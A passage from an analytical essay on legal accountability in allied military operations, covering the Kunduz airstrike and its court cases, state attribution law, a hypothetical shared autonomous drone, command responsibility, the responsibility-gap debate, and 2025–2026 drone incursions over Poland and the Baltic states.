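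The strike is also hard to defend as disciplined initiative. German prosecutors later described ISAF's rules of engagement as a self-imposed restriction in the interests of a long-term political solution, which gave civilians more protection than the law of war required. Klein departed from those rules while serving a narrower purpose, the safety of his base.

### Counting the dead

Nobody has established how many people died. The inquiries reached very different figures, which the European Court of Human Rights collected.

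| Who counted | Killed | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|
| Afghan presidential commission, September 2009 | 99 | 30 |
| UN mission in Afghanistan, January 2010 | 109 names on its list | 74 |
| German federal prosecutors, April 2010 | About 50 killed or injured | Significantly fewer than the Taliban |
| German parliamentary commission, 2011, summarising other reports | 14 to 142 | 14 to 113 |

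The fireball burned many bodies beyond recognition, and local people removed the dead within hours. Prosecutors held that religious and social custom ruled out exhumation and DNA analysis. The number of casualties is still disputed. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a legal group that supported the victims' families, states in *ECtHR Grand Chamber heard Kunduz airstrike case* that the bombs killed or injured more than 100 people, mainly civilians. In 2021, two judges from the German court that had rejected the families' claims wrote that no more than 12 or 13 people had died.

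The prosecutors were investigating what Klein had believed when he gave the order. The number of dead mattered less to them because a count taken afterwards could not establish what he had believed.

### Inquiries, resignations and a closed criminal case

ISAF's commander sent a team to Kunduz on the day of the strike. The team watched the F-15s' video, questioned Klein and others, and recommended a full investigation, which a joint board completed on 26 October. A German military police team also arrived on the day of the strike, but soldiers from Klein's own base had already inspected the sandbank without it. They found a few destroyed cars and no bodies, and came under fire during the inspection.

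The political consequences came from how the German government handled information about the strike. Franz Josef Jung, the defence minister at the time, repeatedly denied that civilians had died. In late November, the head of the armed forces, General Wolfgang Schneiderhan, and a senior defence official resigned over allegations of a cover-up. Jung, who had since become labour minister, resigned a day later. According to the government, a preliminary disciplinary inquiry found no fault with Klein, and he became a brigadier general in 2013.

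The Federal Prosecutor General opened a criminal investigation of Klein and the staff sergeant on 12 March 2010, after six months of preliminary work, and closed it five weeks later. Under Germany's code of international crimes, the prosecutor had to show that Klein intended to cause disproportionate civilian harm or was certain that he would. He found that Klein had expected no civilians to be there. The nearest village was at least 850 metres away, it was the middle of the night, the informant had been reliable before, and the video was consistent with his report.

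The prosecutor considered murder under ordinary criminal law separately, and accepted that the elements of the offence were present, but held that the strike was lawful under the law of war, which gave Klein a defence. The prosecutor reasoned that even if Klein should have expected several dozen civilian deaths, they would not have been out of all proportion to the military advantage. Any breach of ISAF's rules of engagement was irrelevant, because those rules were stricter than the law.

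This matters for mission command because rules of engagement are the main way an alliance limits what its subordinates, human or machine, may do. An officer who breaks them exceeds his authority and may lose his career, if his nation chooses to discipline him, but the breach does not by itself make him a criminal or his state a wrongdoer.

### The families' claims and *Hanan v. Germany*

Germany voluntarily paid 5,000 dollars for each of 91 people killed and 11 injured, without admitting liability. Abdul Hanan, the father of the two brothers, and another claimant sued for compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim in 2016. It held that individuals could not generally claim compensation from a state directly under the law of war, and that German law on state liability did not cover harm to foreigners by German forces in a war abroad. It also held that Klein had breached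 no duty in any case. The court did not decide whether anyone could sue Germany for operations under NATO command.

Hanan's other case, about the criminal investigation, went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. He argued that Germany had not investigated the deaths effectively, as the court's reading of the right to life requires. He said that prosecutors had interviewed no Afghan witnesses and had closed the case four days after he filed his complaint with them. He did not ask the court to rule on the airstrike's legality, as Verfassungsblog (2021), a legal commentary site, pointed out.

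Germany replied that the court had no jurisdiction. It argued that the UN Security Council had ultimate authority over ISAF, so the military action was not legally attributable to Germany. Denmark, France, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom intervened on Germany's side and warned that a ruling against Germany could make states less willing to join operations abroad.

The European Court of Human Rights found that it had jurisdiction over the investigation, because ISAF's agreement with the Afghan authorities gave each contributing state exclusive criminal jurisdiction over its own soldiers. Germany was obliged to investigate a possible war crime by its soldiers, and nobody else could, including Afghanistan. Three judges dissented on this point because they thought the majority had extended the court's jurisdiction without justification.

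The court examined the quality of the investigation and found unanimously that Germany had not violated the right to life, according to its press release, reprinted in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). The judges criticised Klein's participation in interviews and visits in the days after the strike, when investigators were examining his own responsibility. But the decisive evidence included radio recordings and thermal images that he could not have altered, and nobody disputed who had given the order.

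An automated weapon can keep much better records than the command post in Kunduz did. Its logs may show what it detected, how it classified each object and when it fired. But such logs would have been of limited help in Klein's case, which was decided by what he believed. Investigators of a machine's act would have to ask what the person who switched it on believed at the time, perhaps days before it fired.

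### Whose act is it?

British investigators easily attributed the missile that hit the Tornado in 2003 to the United States, because an American crew had fired an American weapon. At Kunduz, a German officer ordered American aircrews to attack, within a force that NATO commanded under a UN mandate. A court could in principle attribute parts of what happened to Germany, the United States, NATO or the UN.

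The rules come mainly from the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. It completed articles on the responsibility of states in 2001 and of international organisations in 2011. Neither text is a treaty, but courts accept much of the 2001 text as reflecting customary law. Less practice supports the articles on international organisations.

A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces. When a state lends troops to an international organisation but keeps some authority over them, the 2011 articles attribute a particular act to the organisation if it had "effective control" over that act. Because this test depends on the facts of each act, attribution can differ from the organisation chart, and can even differ between two acts by the same unit on the same day.

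Judges have not applied it consistently. In *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights rejected two complaints from Kosovo. One concerned an unexploded cluster bomblet that had killed a boy and injured his brother in an area where French troops were serving. The other concerned a man whom the NATO-led force had detained. The court attributed the conduct to the United Nations, reasoning that the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" over the force. The complainants could not bring a case against the UN in the same court, because the UN is not a party to the European Convention. The Law Commission later argued in its commentary that control of operations matters more than ultimate control, because ultimate control hardly implies any part in the act itself.

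Four years later, in *Al-Jedda*, the same court held Britain responsible for interning a man in Iraq for more than three years. A Security Council resolution had authorised the multinational force there, but the court found that the Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over what the British soldiers did.

The Dutch Supreme Court went further in *Nuhanović* (2013). Dutch peacekeepers under UN command at Srebrenica in 1995 had made Hasan Nuhanović's brother leave the Dutch compound, and Bosnian Serb forces killed him and his father, who went with him. The court held that the same conduct could be attributed to both the UN and the Netherlands, and that the Dutch government had effective control because it was closely involved in the evacuation. The appeal court had also counted the power to prevent the conduct as evidence of control, even where a government had given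 no specific instruction.

The European Court of Human Rights could have reconciled these cases in *Hanan*, where both sides argued at length over whether the strike was attributable to Germany. Germany relied on *Behrami*, while Hanan's lawyers relied on *Al-Jedda* and the fact that Klein had ordered the strike without involving any superior. The Court declined to decide because Hanan had complained only about the investigation, and it added that its finding on jurisdiction did not make the strike itself attributable to Germany. The effective control test favours Hanan, because neither NATO nor the Security Council had any part in the decision to bomb. But no court in these proceedings has ruled on whose act the strike was.

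### A drone that three allies share

In an imaginary case, Norway lends an armed drone to a NATO operation, along with a small crew that maintains it, updates its software and can ground it. An Estonian radar post sends the drone a track labelled as a missile launcher. A Spanish officer with tactical control has set the permitted area and type of target and switched the drone to autonomous mode. The drone follows the track out of the permitted area and hits a bus full of civilians. The drone network that allies plan for NATO's eastern flank may similarly spread responsibility over three places.

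The drone is equipment, not an organ of any state, so legal responsibility depends on the conduct of the people who used it. The Spanish officer chose to send it out, which makes Spain the obvious state to hold responsible, unless NATO exercised effective control over how he used it. The Norwegian crew could have grounded the drone or narrowed its limits, so Norway would also share responsibility under the Dutch appeal court's reasoning. That argument would be much weaker if Norway had handed over the drone without a crew and kept no access to its software. The act attributable to Estonia is sending a wrong label.

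Under *Behrami*, all three governments might avoid a claim in Strasbourg if the Security Council had authorised the operation and kept ultimate authority over it. They could not use this argument if the allies had launched the operation in collective self-defence, without a UN mandate.

Spain could also object that the drone had left the area its officer set, so nobody had authorised the attack. The objection would fail if the subordinate were human. Under the articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state organ acting in that capacity is attributed to the state even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. In the Caire case, Mexican officers demanded money from a Frenchman and shot him when he did not pay. An arbitral commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had acted under cover of their status and used the means it gave them. The treaty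 rules for wars between states go further and make a party responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces.

A drone is not a state organ or an official, so applying this rule to it directly would be an analogy. A lawyer can reach much the same result by treating the officer's decision to launch the drone as the state's act and the strike on the bus as its consequence. Either way, Spain could not escape responsibility by showing that the drone had acted outside its orders. If it could, governments would have an incentive to write narrow orders and field unreliable weapons.

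A claimant must prove both that the act is attributable to the state and that the state breached an obligation, and the Kunduz claims failed in Germany on breach. The law of war permits some attacks that kill civilians, but it requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check the target, and forbids them to attack if they expect excessive civilian harm. A claimant against Spain would therefore have to look at what its officer and his superiors did before launch. They might have sent the drone into an area where buses were common, relied on a single radar label, or had no means of calling it back. If they had taken every feasible precaution and the software failed in a way that no test had revealed, a court might well find that the act was attributable to Spain but that Spain had done nothing unlawful.

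A state can still be responsible when no individual is guilty. The articles on state responsibility contain no general requirement of intent or negligence, so whether fault matters depends on the obligation. A court could find that an army's precautions were inadequate as a whole without deciding which of fifty officials and engineers was at fault. When several states are responsible for the same wrong, the articles allow a claim against each, though the victims cannot recover more than their loss.

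Finding a court is harder. One government can complain to another about a breach, but allies are reluctant to do so. The families at Kunduz had to sue as individuals under German law, but the judges held that it did not cover them.

### Helping another state to commit a wrong

Norway and Estonia might also answer for helping Spain. Under article 16 of the state articles, a state is responsible for aiding another's wrongful act if it knew the circumstances and the act would also have been wrongful if the aiding state had committed it. The Law Commission's commentary adds that the state must give the help with a view to facilitating the wrongful act, though lawyers dispute how strictly to read this.

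The condition protects allies who help in good faith. If Norway believed that its drone worked and Estonia believed that its radar had found a launcher, neither knowingly assisted an attack on a bus. If Norwegian tests had shown that the software confused buses with launchers, and Norway lent the drone without telling anyone, it would have known of a danger but not that Spain was going to commit a particular unlawful attack. Article 16 suits the case of an ally that keeps supplying bombs to a government it knows is shelling hospitals, but not careless integration, in which each participant hands on a defective component and assumes that somebody else has checked the whole system.

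Norway and Estonia also have their own duties, whether or not Spain acted unlawfully. In *Hanan*, the European Court of Human Rights cited the obligation of states in multinational operations to ensure that their national contingents respect the law of war. States bound by the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether a new weapon would be lawful to use. If a lender ignored its own test results, a claim based on these duties is more promising than one based on complicity.

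### Command responsibility

Individuals answer under criminal law, which asks more. Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for crimes that subordinates committed and he failed to prevent or punish. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, applies it to a military commander under four main conditions:

- Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
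- The crime resulted from a failure to exercise control over them properly.
- The commander knew, or owing to the circumstances at the time should have known, that they were committing such crimes or about to.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them for prosecution.

"Should have known" is a fairly demanding standard for commanders. An officer cannot escape liability by ignoring reports, and a court can convict him for something close to negligence. The standard seems to fit the Spanish officer's case well, especially if he had heard that the same drone had left its area twice before.

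Command responsibility under article 28 of the Rome Statute fails here because it requires somebody else to have committed a crime. A drone has no intent and cannot commit one, so the officer has no crime to prevent or punish. The same requirement would have protected Klein's superiors once prosecutors had decided that he committed no crime.

Prosecutors could instead charge the Spanish officer for his own decision to use the drone. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and a person has knowledge of a consequence if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. An officer who launched a drone knowing that it would hit civilians could therefore be guilty of a war crime, but one who only suspected that it might would probably not be. National law may criminalise more conduct, and Hanan argued that German prosecutors should have examined negligent manslaughter.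 They had ruled that out because they found the strike lawful under the law of war, which they treated as a defence to any ordinary crime.

The officer could also rely on Klein's most successful argument, good faith, by saying he believed the target was a launcher because the track was labelled as one. Klein had to show why he trusted an informant. An officer who had been told to trust the allied network, and who could not check the basis for an Estonian label, would find it even easier to persuade a prosecutor that he had acted in good faith.

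An alliance also makes it harder to identify the commander. Effective control means the practical ability to prevent crimes or have them punished. If the Norwegian crew committed a crime, such as deliberately marking a bus as a launcher, the Spanish officer could stop the mission but could not discipline them. Their Norwegian superior could discipline them but might know nothing about the mission. Article 28 allows for this in part, since an officer who cannot punish a crime can still report it. But distance can still help a defendant. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what he could do about troops in another country.

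### The accountability gap

Philosophers had described this problem before any army faced it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour because they control it, which means they can predict and influence it. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its maker and its operator may be unable to do either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms that it cannot justly blame on anyone.

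Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), asking who could be blamed if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a human soldier did it. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose wrongly, and the more autonomous it is, the less its choices are theirs. The commander who sent it did not choose the target. Armies do hold officers responsible for the risks of firing inaccurate artillery, but Sparrow thought that treating the weapon this way meant denying that it really chose its targets. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. He believed that fighting a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

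Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of a responsibility gap, though they cite later writers for it and do not discuss *The Responsibility Gap* or *Killer Robots*. They point out that any such system is deployed through a hierarchy of control and a series of human decisions to approve its design, test it, buy it and send it on a mission. A "chain of responsibility is always present", they write, and people should not hide it by pretending that no human decided anything. They would place accountability at the level of the military unit, under the doctrine and regulations that already apply there, rather than on a single operator with a stop button.

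This is a good answer to a minister who claims that the machine did it, because there will be people to name and decisions to examine. It also exposes a weakness in Sparrow's argument, which moves quickly from the commander not choosing the target to his not being to blame. If he knew that the drone was unpredictable and sent it over a busy road, he can deserve blame for that, just as a man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground can for a bite he did not order.

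But identifying who made the decisions does not show that any of them did wrong, and the gap argument is about wrongdoing. Kunduz is a useful test because people made the decisions at every step before the strike. Investigators knew within days who had spoken to the informant, declared troops in contact, refused the show of force and ordered the bombs, and they could hear the radio traffic. Even so, nobody was held legally to blame for the deaths. Prosecutors charged nobody, the German courts found no breach of duty, and the officer who gave the order was promoted.

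That outcome is defensible if Klein honestly and reasonably believed that only fighters were present. The deaths would then have been a terrible mistake, and the law of war has always left some mistakes unpunished. The German government told the Strasbourg court that there was no accountability gap, because states remain bound by the law of war and their own criminal law. The parliamentary commission's findings weaken the case for that outcome, since they suggest that Klein broke rules that might have prevented the strike.

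Either way, prosecutors could ask what Klein knew, and the answer could have convicted him. If the recordings had caught him saying that he could see children, he would have faced a very different case. With the drone, investigators may ask everyone in the chain the same question and find no one culpable. The Norwegian engineers tested the software to the agreed standard, the Estonian operator passed on what the radar showed, and the Spanish officer stayed within his instructions. They all made their decisions before the strike, as Hepworth and colleagues say they would.

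The reply therefore succeeds when someone in the chain was careless or worse and an inquiry can find out who, but it fails when everyone took reasonable care. It is also weak in the situation an alliance is most likely to produce, where each nation was slightly careless and assumed another had done the checking, and no single lapse is serious enough to punish. Holding the unit accountable does not solve this, because a court cannot imprison a unit, and the example involves three units from different countries with separate systems of discipline.

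An alliance could make someone answerable without claiming that they were guilty. It could name an officer who must explain any strike outside the permitted area and may lose their command over it, and the states could agree in advance to compensate victims without proof of fault. This would partly answer the objection, because the families would be entitled to an explanation and money. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted someone to bear the blame for the deaths, but punishing a careful officer just to have someone to blame would be unjust. After Kunduz, the German government paid the families 5,000 dollars for each death at its own discretion, and no court found that anyone had wronged them.

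## Drones over Poland and other allied territory, 2025 and 2026

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland, and Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down at least three. Officers and pilots decided when to fire, so no machine was acting on its own. The incursion tested how allies share authority over a member's territory, where the host government controls the airspace and NATO directs many of the aircraft. In 2026, allied pilots over the Baltic states also shot down several drones that Ukraine, a partner of the alliance, had probably launched at Russia and lost control of.

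### The night of 9–10 September 2025

Russia was attacking Ukraine with drones at the time. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that 21 drones had entered Polish airspace, most of them from Belarus (Liang, 2025, *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*). His foreign minister, Sikorski, counted 19 breaches and said the Polish and NATO air forces thought Russia had sent the drones there deliberately (Sikorski, 2025, *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace*).

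Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, listed the forces involved in a statement NATO (2025) published the next morning: Polish F-16s, Dutch F-35s, an Italian early-warning aircraft, a NATO tanker and German Patriots. A Polish Saab 340 radar aircraft also flew for more than nine hours, according to The Aviationist (2025). A NATO spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that no American military aircraft took part (*NATO Fighters Shoot Down Russian Drones Over Poland*). According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Dutch F-35s shoot down Russian drones over Poland* (2025), the Polish and Dutch jets made the kills and the Patriot units went on high alert.

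Poland's Armed Forces Operational Commander chose the targets. According to his command's statement, quoted in MILMAG (2025), Polish and allied radars tracked several objects and he decided to neutralise those that could pose a threat. DW similarly reports that Poland's military leaders identified at least three drones as a significant threat. The rest flew on until they crashed or left.

That accounts for the Polish F-16s, but the Dutch F-35s were in Poland as part of NATO's defence of its eastern flank. The Netherlands kept full command of them, so a Dutch pilot could fire only because the Dutch government had agreed, either beforehand or that night. The public record doesn't show which, how the Polish commander's choice of target reached the Dutch cockpit, or how long any of the decisions took. The Saab's nine hours in the air indicate how long the operation lasted, but a commander might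 have needed ten seconds or ten minutes to approve each shot.

Two weeks later, after three Russian MiG-31 fighters had spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, journalists asked Rutte about the authority to fire. According to NATO's (2025) transcript of the press conference, he said that commanders decide in real time whether to fire, based on an intruder's intent, its weapons and the risk to people and infrastructure. He added that General Alexus Grynkewich, the SACEUR, had all the authority he needed "in a trickle-down way", so that commanders on the ground could take the final decision. Swedish, Finnish and Italian aircraft had escorted the MiGs out because nobody judged them an immediate threat.

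Sikorski had told the UN Security Council the day before that Poland would shoot down intruders whether they came deliberately or by mistake. A German reporter asked Rutte whether Poland had the right to do that on its own or was bound by common rules of engagement. Rutte declined to comment. Under the doctrine, Poland can probably apply its own rules to F-16s under its own command, but it cannot impose them on a Dutch pilot flying for NATO. On a night like 10 September, Polish and Dutch pilots could therefore be chasing the same drone under different rules.

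### Whether caveats slowed the response

A month later, Tidey reported that NATO officials maintained that national caveats had caused no problem over Poland. Rutte agreed that the allies had responded "as we should have", although earlier that week he had said caveats were "holding us back". Matthew Whitaker, the American ambassador to NATO, complained that caveats on fighter jets in particular made it harder for SACEUR to respond immediately.

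These statements are compatible. A rule that a pilot must see the target, instead of relying on radar, causes delay only if a pilot bound by it is in position to fire. The Polish and Dutch pilots did fire, so their rules evidently allowed it. The Italian aircraft was there to find targets, and nobody needed the Patriots to shoot. A commander who knows which allies have strict rules can also give them other tasks, and then no delay is recorded.

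On another night, waiting for visual confirmation could give a drone time to fly from open fields to a town. Drones of the type Russia uses fly at roughly 180 kilometres an hour, so one would travel another 15 kilometres if a pilot needed five extra minutes to get close enough to see it in the dark. But a pilot who looks before firing is less likely to destroy a light aircraft with a broken transponder. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003 fired at a symbol on a screen without seeing the aircraft.

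The officials' claim is hard to check without decision times, and the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, seemed less satisfied than the officials. His pilots had just shot down drones, yet he told Tidey's outlet that differing regulations make things "complicated when things get tough", and he wanted a single set of rules. His Swedish counterpart, Pål Jonson, recommended Sweden's practice, in which the pilot or the ship's commander decides. That is close to mission command, with the government as the superior. Rafael Loss, the analyst who traced caveats to governments' reluctance to delegate killing, thought the allies were keener to reduce them than in 2006 but called their disappearance "far-fetched". He also warned that if a state fires alone, its allies may disagree with what it did.

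### Eastern Sentry and the new air defence mission

Rutte and Grynkewich announced Eastern Sentry at a press conference two days after the incursion (NATO, 2025). Under it, allies sent more fighters, surveillance planes, refuelling aircraft and air defence systems to the eastern flank. Rutte also wanted cheaper weapons, because NATO could not keep firing missiles worth half a million or a million at drones worth one or two thousand.

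In July 2026, allied leaders changed who could order a shot by agreeing at a summit in Ankara to turn Baltic Air Policing, the rotating fighter mission that had guarded the Baltic states since 2004, into an air defence mission. Additional aircraft had not by themselves changed this. Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, explained in European Pravda's *NATO to expand Baltic air policing mission* (2026) that air policing suited peacetime, when fighters intercept intruders and escort them away. The new mission's mandate includes destroying objects that threaten Baltic airspace.

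Pilots on NATO's Baltic air mission may now destroy a direct threat without further political approval from capitals, according to LB.ua's *НАТО змінює місію повітряного патрулювання Балтії на місію протиповітряної оборони* (2026), which cites Reuters. In the same article, Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said that NATO's air operations centre at Uedem in Germany would decide whether to intercept or destroy a target. *NATO Converts Baltic Air Policing Into an Air Defence Mission*, published by the small analysis site Großwald, describes the chain of command as running from SACEUR through Uedem to the cockpit and quotes Pevkur as saying that "there are no longer any restrictions preventing the pilot from pressing the button".

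He was more guarded in ERR News' *NATO's Baltic Air Policing mission upgrades to air defense mission* (2026), saying that the main difference lay in the authorities given to SACEUR and the pilots, but that he could not go into details. The public therefore does not know what counts as a direct threat, or whether a contributing state can still attach conditions. In the terms used for machines, the governments seem to have given advance authorisation for a class of targets, while a person still gives specific authorisation for each shot. The reported change concerns pilots and the officers who direct them, and nobody has presented it as permission for an automatic weapon to fire.

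The new arrangement took effect on 1 August, and NATO (2026) describes Eastern Sentry as a bridge to it. The same shift has since applied across the alliance, bringing ground- and sea-based missiles and counter-drone systems into one posture with the fighters. SACEUR is responsible for the whole posture, and three operations centres in Spain, Germany and Norway direct it around the clock.

It is too early to tell whether the delegation has made the defence faster. Daily Baltic's *NATO shifted Baltic air policing to air defence mission in August* (2026) reports that Italian jets shot down a probably Russian drone over Lithuania in mid-September, but Romanian and French jets had already shot down drones under the old mission. In November, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026), four drones and dozens of suspected weather balloons approached from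 Belarus, and pilots tried twice and failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania. They evidently had permission to fire but could not hit the target.

### Ukrainian drones that left their course

Many of the drones that crossed into allied states in 2026 were Ukrainian. Ukraine was attacking the Russian oil ports of Ust-Luga and Primorsk, on the Baltic Sea near Estonia and Finland, and its drones flew along NATO members' borders to reach them. KURV's *Europe Faces Stray Ukrainian Drones As Kyiv Targets Russian Oil Exports* reports that one crashed into the chimney of an Estonian power plant, and that some Baltic states detected drones only when they came down. The table combines the Latvian incidents listed in Adevărul's *Avioanele NATO au doborât o dronă în Letonia* with the drone shot down in Estonia.

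| Date and place, 2026 | What happened | Who decided to fire |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March, Krāslava, Latvia | A Ukrainian drone crashed | Nobody fired |
| 7 May, Rēzekne, Latvia | Two drones crashed at a disused oil depot | Nobody fired |
| 19 May, southern Estonia | A Romanian F-16 shot down a drone | "We decided", according to Estonia's defence minister |
| 8 June, eastern Latvia | French jets shot down a drone, and searchers did not find the wreck | Not stated |
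| 14 August, Latvia | An Italian Eurofighter shot down a drone | Not stated, but after the change that put such decisions at Uedem |

The May shooting involved four countries besides Russia. A Romanian pilot took off from Lithuania and destroyed a drone over Estonia that most probably came from Ukraine. The Associated Press' *Romanian jet shoots down what's believed to have been a Ukrainian drone* quotes Pevkur as saying "we decided that we need to take it down". By "we" he may have meant the Estonian government, or Estonia and NATO together. Either way, Estonia had to consent, because a state has sovereignty over its own airspace.

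If the shot had broken a law, both Estonia and Romania could have claimed the right to prosecute. NATO's members agreed in 1951 that a visiting force must respect the host state's law, and that the state that sent the force has the first right to try offences arising from official duty. The pilot would most likely have answered to a Romanian court, as Colonel Klein answered to German prosecutors after Kunduz. The agreement covers soldiers present in the host state, so it did not apply between Estonia and the Ukrainian crew who had launched the drone from their own country.

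Ukrainian officials apologised for the incursions. They acknowledged that the drones were theirs, aimed at military targets in Russia, and blamed Russian electronic interference for sending them off course. This general admission does not establish who owned each drone, especially one whose wreck nobody found. Estonia accepted the explanation and said it had never allowed anyone to use its airspace for attacks on Russia. Latvia gave the same cause for the June incident, according to CBS News' *Concern of Ukraine war spreading as Latvia says drone shot*, and did so again in August, according to LBC's *Nato jets scrambled as alliance forced to shoot down 'Russian suicide drone'*. The drone described as Russian in the LBC headline was probably Ukrainian. Moscow disputes all this and accuses Kyiv of using NATO airspace as cover, according to Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after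 brief airspace threat*.

Interference can take the form of jamming, which drowns out the satellite signals a drone uses to find its position, or spoofing, which replaces them with false signals so that the drone calculates the wrong position. A spoofed drone may end up in Latvia even though, by its own calculations, it followed its programmed route exactly. A malfunction is a fault in the drone itself, such as a broken compass or a frozen rudder. A drone makes an autonomous choice when its software selects a route or target that no person selected, for example if it recognised fuel tanks in its camera images and attacked them.

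The evidence suggests that jamming or spoofing diverted the stray drones. The lack of a human pilot does not by itself make their flights AI decisions. The tanks at the Rēzekne depot would have looked much like the oil installations Ukraine was attacking. That resemblance might raise suspicion, but it is not evidence that software selected the tanks. An investigator would need a drone's logs, or at least its guidance unit, to tell whether it was spoofed or its software selected the wrong target.

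All these drones were outside their authorisation once they crossed the border, whatever the cause, because Ukraine had authorised attacks only on Russia. The cause matters more to whether Ukraine is responsible under international law. Under the articles on state responsibility, a state may plead force majeure if an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to meet an obligation. The Law Commission's commentary mentions bad weather that drives a state's aircraft over foreign territory, and jamming looks similar. But a state that has assumed the risk cannot use the plea. Ukraine could plead force majeure more easily in March than in August, because by August drones had been straying for months and Pevkur had repeatedly advised Ukraine to keep their routes as far from NATO as possible. The Baltic governments have little wish to test the argument,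 since they all support Ukraine's war effort and regard Russia as the cause.

After the drones came down in Latvia on 7 May, the defence minister, Andris Sprūds, resigned and his party withdrew its support. The prime minister, Evika Siliņa, resigned within days of him. Although Latvia had neither launched nor steered the drones, both lost office because voters and coalition partners held them responsible for the response.

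### The sea drone in the Ionian

Much less is known about an uncrewed Ukrainian surface vessel found adrift in the Ionian Sea, off western Greece. According to the Greek outlet Newsbeast, a reporter asked Admiral Giuseppe Cavo Dragone, the Italian chair of NATO's Military Committee, about it at a press conference. He replied that smaller countries typically use such methods against larger ones, that he was not excusing anybody, and that questions of sovereignty and political consequences were for politicians.

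Newsbeast does not report who decided what to do with the vessel or what Ukraine acknowledged about it. The applicable law would depend on where the vessel was. Greece claims 12 nautical miles of territorial sea in the Ionian, and Greek law would govern the recovery and any investigation inside that limit. Ukraine might reply that a warship is immune from another state's jurisdiction, but the law of the sea defines a warship partly by its commanding officer and crew, and this vessel had neither aboard. "Adrift" means that nobody was controlling the vessel. Somebody may have jammed it, its engine may have failed or its operators may have abandoned it, but nothing points to an autonomous choice.

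### Who pays for the damage

If an allied force damages a house inside NATO territory, the owner has a better route to compensation than the families at Kunduz, who relied on a discretionary payment from Germany. Article VIII of the 1951 agreement on visiting forces, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Status of Forces Agreement* (1951), lets the owner claim against the host state under the law that applies to damage by the host's own forces. The host pays in its own currency and sends the other states concerned a proposed division of the cost. No reply within two months counts as acceptance.

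The owner therefore need not work out whose missile it was. Suppose that Norwegian and Spanish forces are stationed in Estonia, and that a drone strike causes €500,000 of damage there. The shares would be:

| Who was responsible | Norway pays | Spain pays | Estonia, the host, pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway alone | €375,000 | Nothing | €125,000 |
| Norway and Spain | €200,000 | €200,000 | €100,000 |
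| Norway, Spain and Estonia | €166,667 | €166,667 | €166,667 |
| Norwegian or Spanish forces, but nobody can tell which | €200,000 | €200,000 | €100,000 |

If one visiting state is solely responsible, it pays 75% and the host 25%. If several states are responsible, they pay equal shares, but a host that was not responsible pays half as much as each visitor, which gives 2:2:1 with two visitors. The last row covers damage that allied forces caused but that nobody can attribute to particular forces. The states concerned split the cost equally, except that a host whose forces did not cause the damage again pays half as much as each visitor. The third row would fit the shared drone whose target an Estonian radar post had mislabelled.

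The rule for unattributable damage suits systems that several allies operate together, because the victim gets paid even if no one establishes whose software failed. However, it can also give a state a financial reason to withhold evidence. If Norway's logs would prove that its drone alone did the damage, releasing them would raise its bill from €200,000 to €375,000. The agreement obliges states to cooperate in obtaining evidence, which offers some protection, but a state may also be reluctant to release its drone's software or data for reasons other than money.

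The agreement has a separate rule for "unauthorised use" of a military vehicle, presumably meant for cases such as a soldier borrowing a jeep without permission. Under that rule, the sending state may choose whether to offer any compensation. A government might argue that a drone that left its permitted area was in unauthorised use, and so avoid paying its 75% share. The argument is weak, since someone authorised the flight and nobody took the drone without permission. The ordinary procedure also covers any "occurrence" for which a force is legally responsible, which is broad enough to include a software failure. If the states still disagreed, an arbitrator chosen from the host's serving or retired senior judges would decide.

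The 1951 agreement defines a force as personnel in another member's territory. On a literal reading, a drone flown into Estonia by a crew who never left Norway might fall outside the claims procedure. Stray Ukrainian drones are even less likely to be covered, because Ukraine did not sign the agreement, and the later one that extends its terms to partner states also concerns forces visiting by arrangement.

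War removes much of this protection, because under Article XV the procedure does not apply to war damage in hostilities to which the North Atlantic Treaty applies. The agreement does not define "war damage". On 10 September 2025, Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the treaty, and Tusk reminded Poles that NATO was not at war, so the exclusion probably did not apply that night. It would apply in a full-scale attack on the eastern flank, when allied machines would be doing the most damage.

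During the incursion, an object wrecked a house in the Polish village of Wyryki-Wola, a case that could have tested the procedure. Early reports blamed a drone. The War Zone's *Poland Investigating Whether Its F-16's AIM-120 Missile Destroyed A Home* (2025) describes a later report in the newspaper Rzeczpospolita, which cited unnamed security sources as saying the object was an AIM-120 missile from a Polish F-16. Prosecutors had not identified the object as a drone or part of one when RBC-Ukraine covered the story. Radio Kraków found a resident who said he had seen a fighter fire at a large drone and miss. The newspaper's account is plausible, but these reports do not establish the cause. If the newspaper is right, Polish forces did the damage and there is no cost to share with a visiting force. If the missile had been Dutch, the Netherlands would have had to pay three quarters of the cost.

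### Responses agreed in advance

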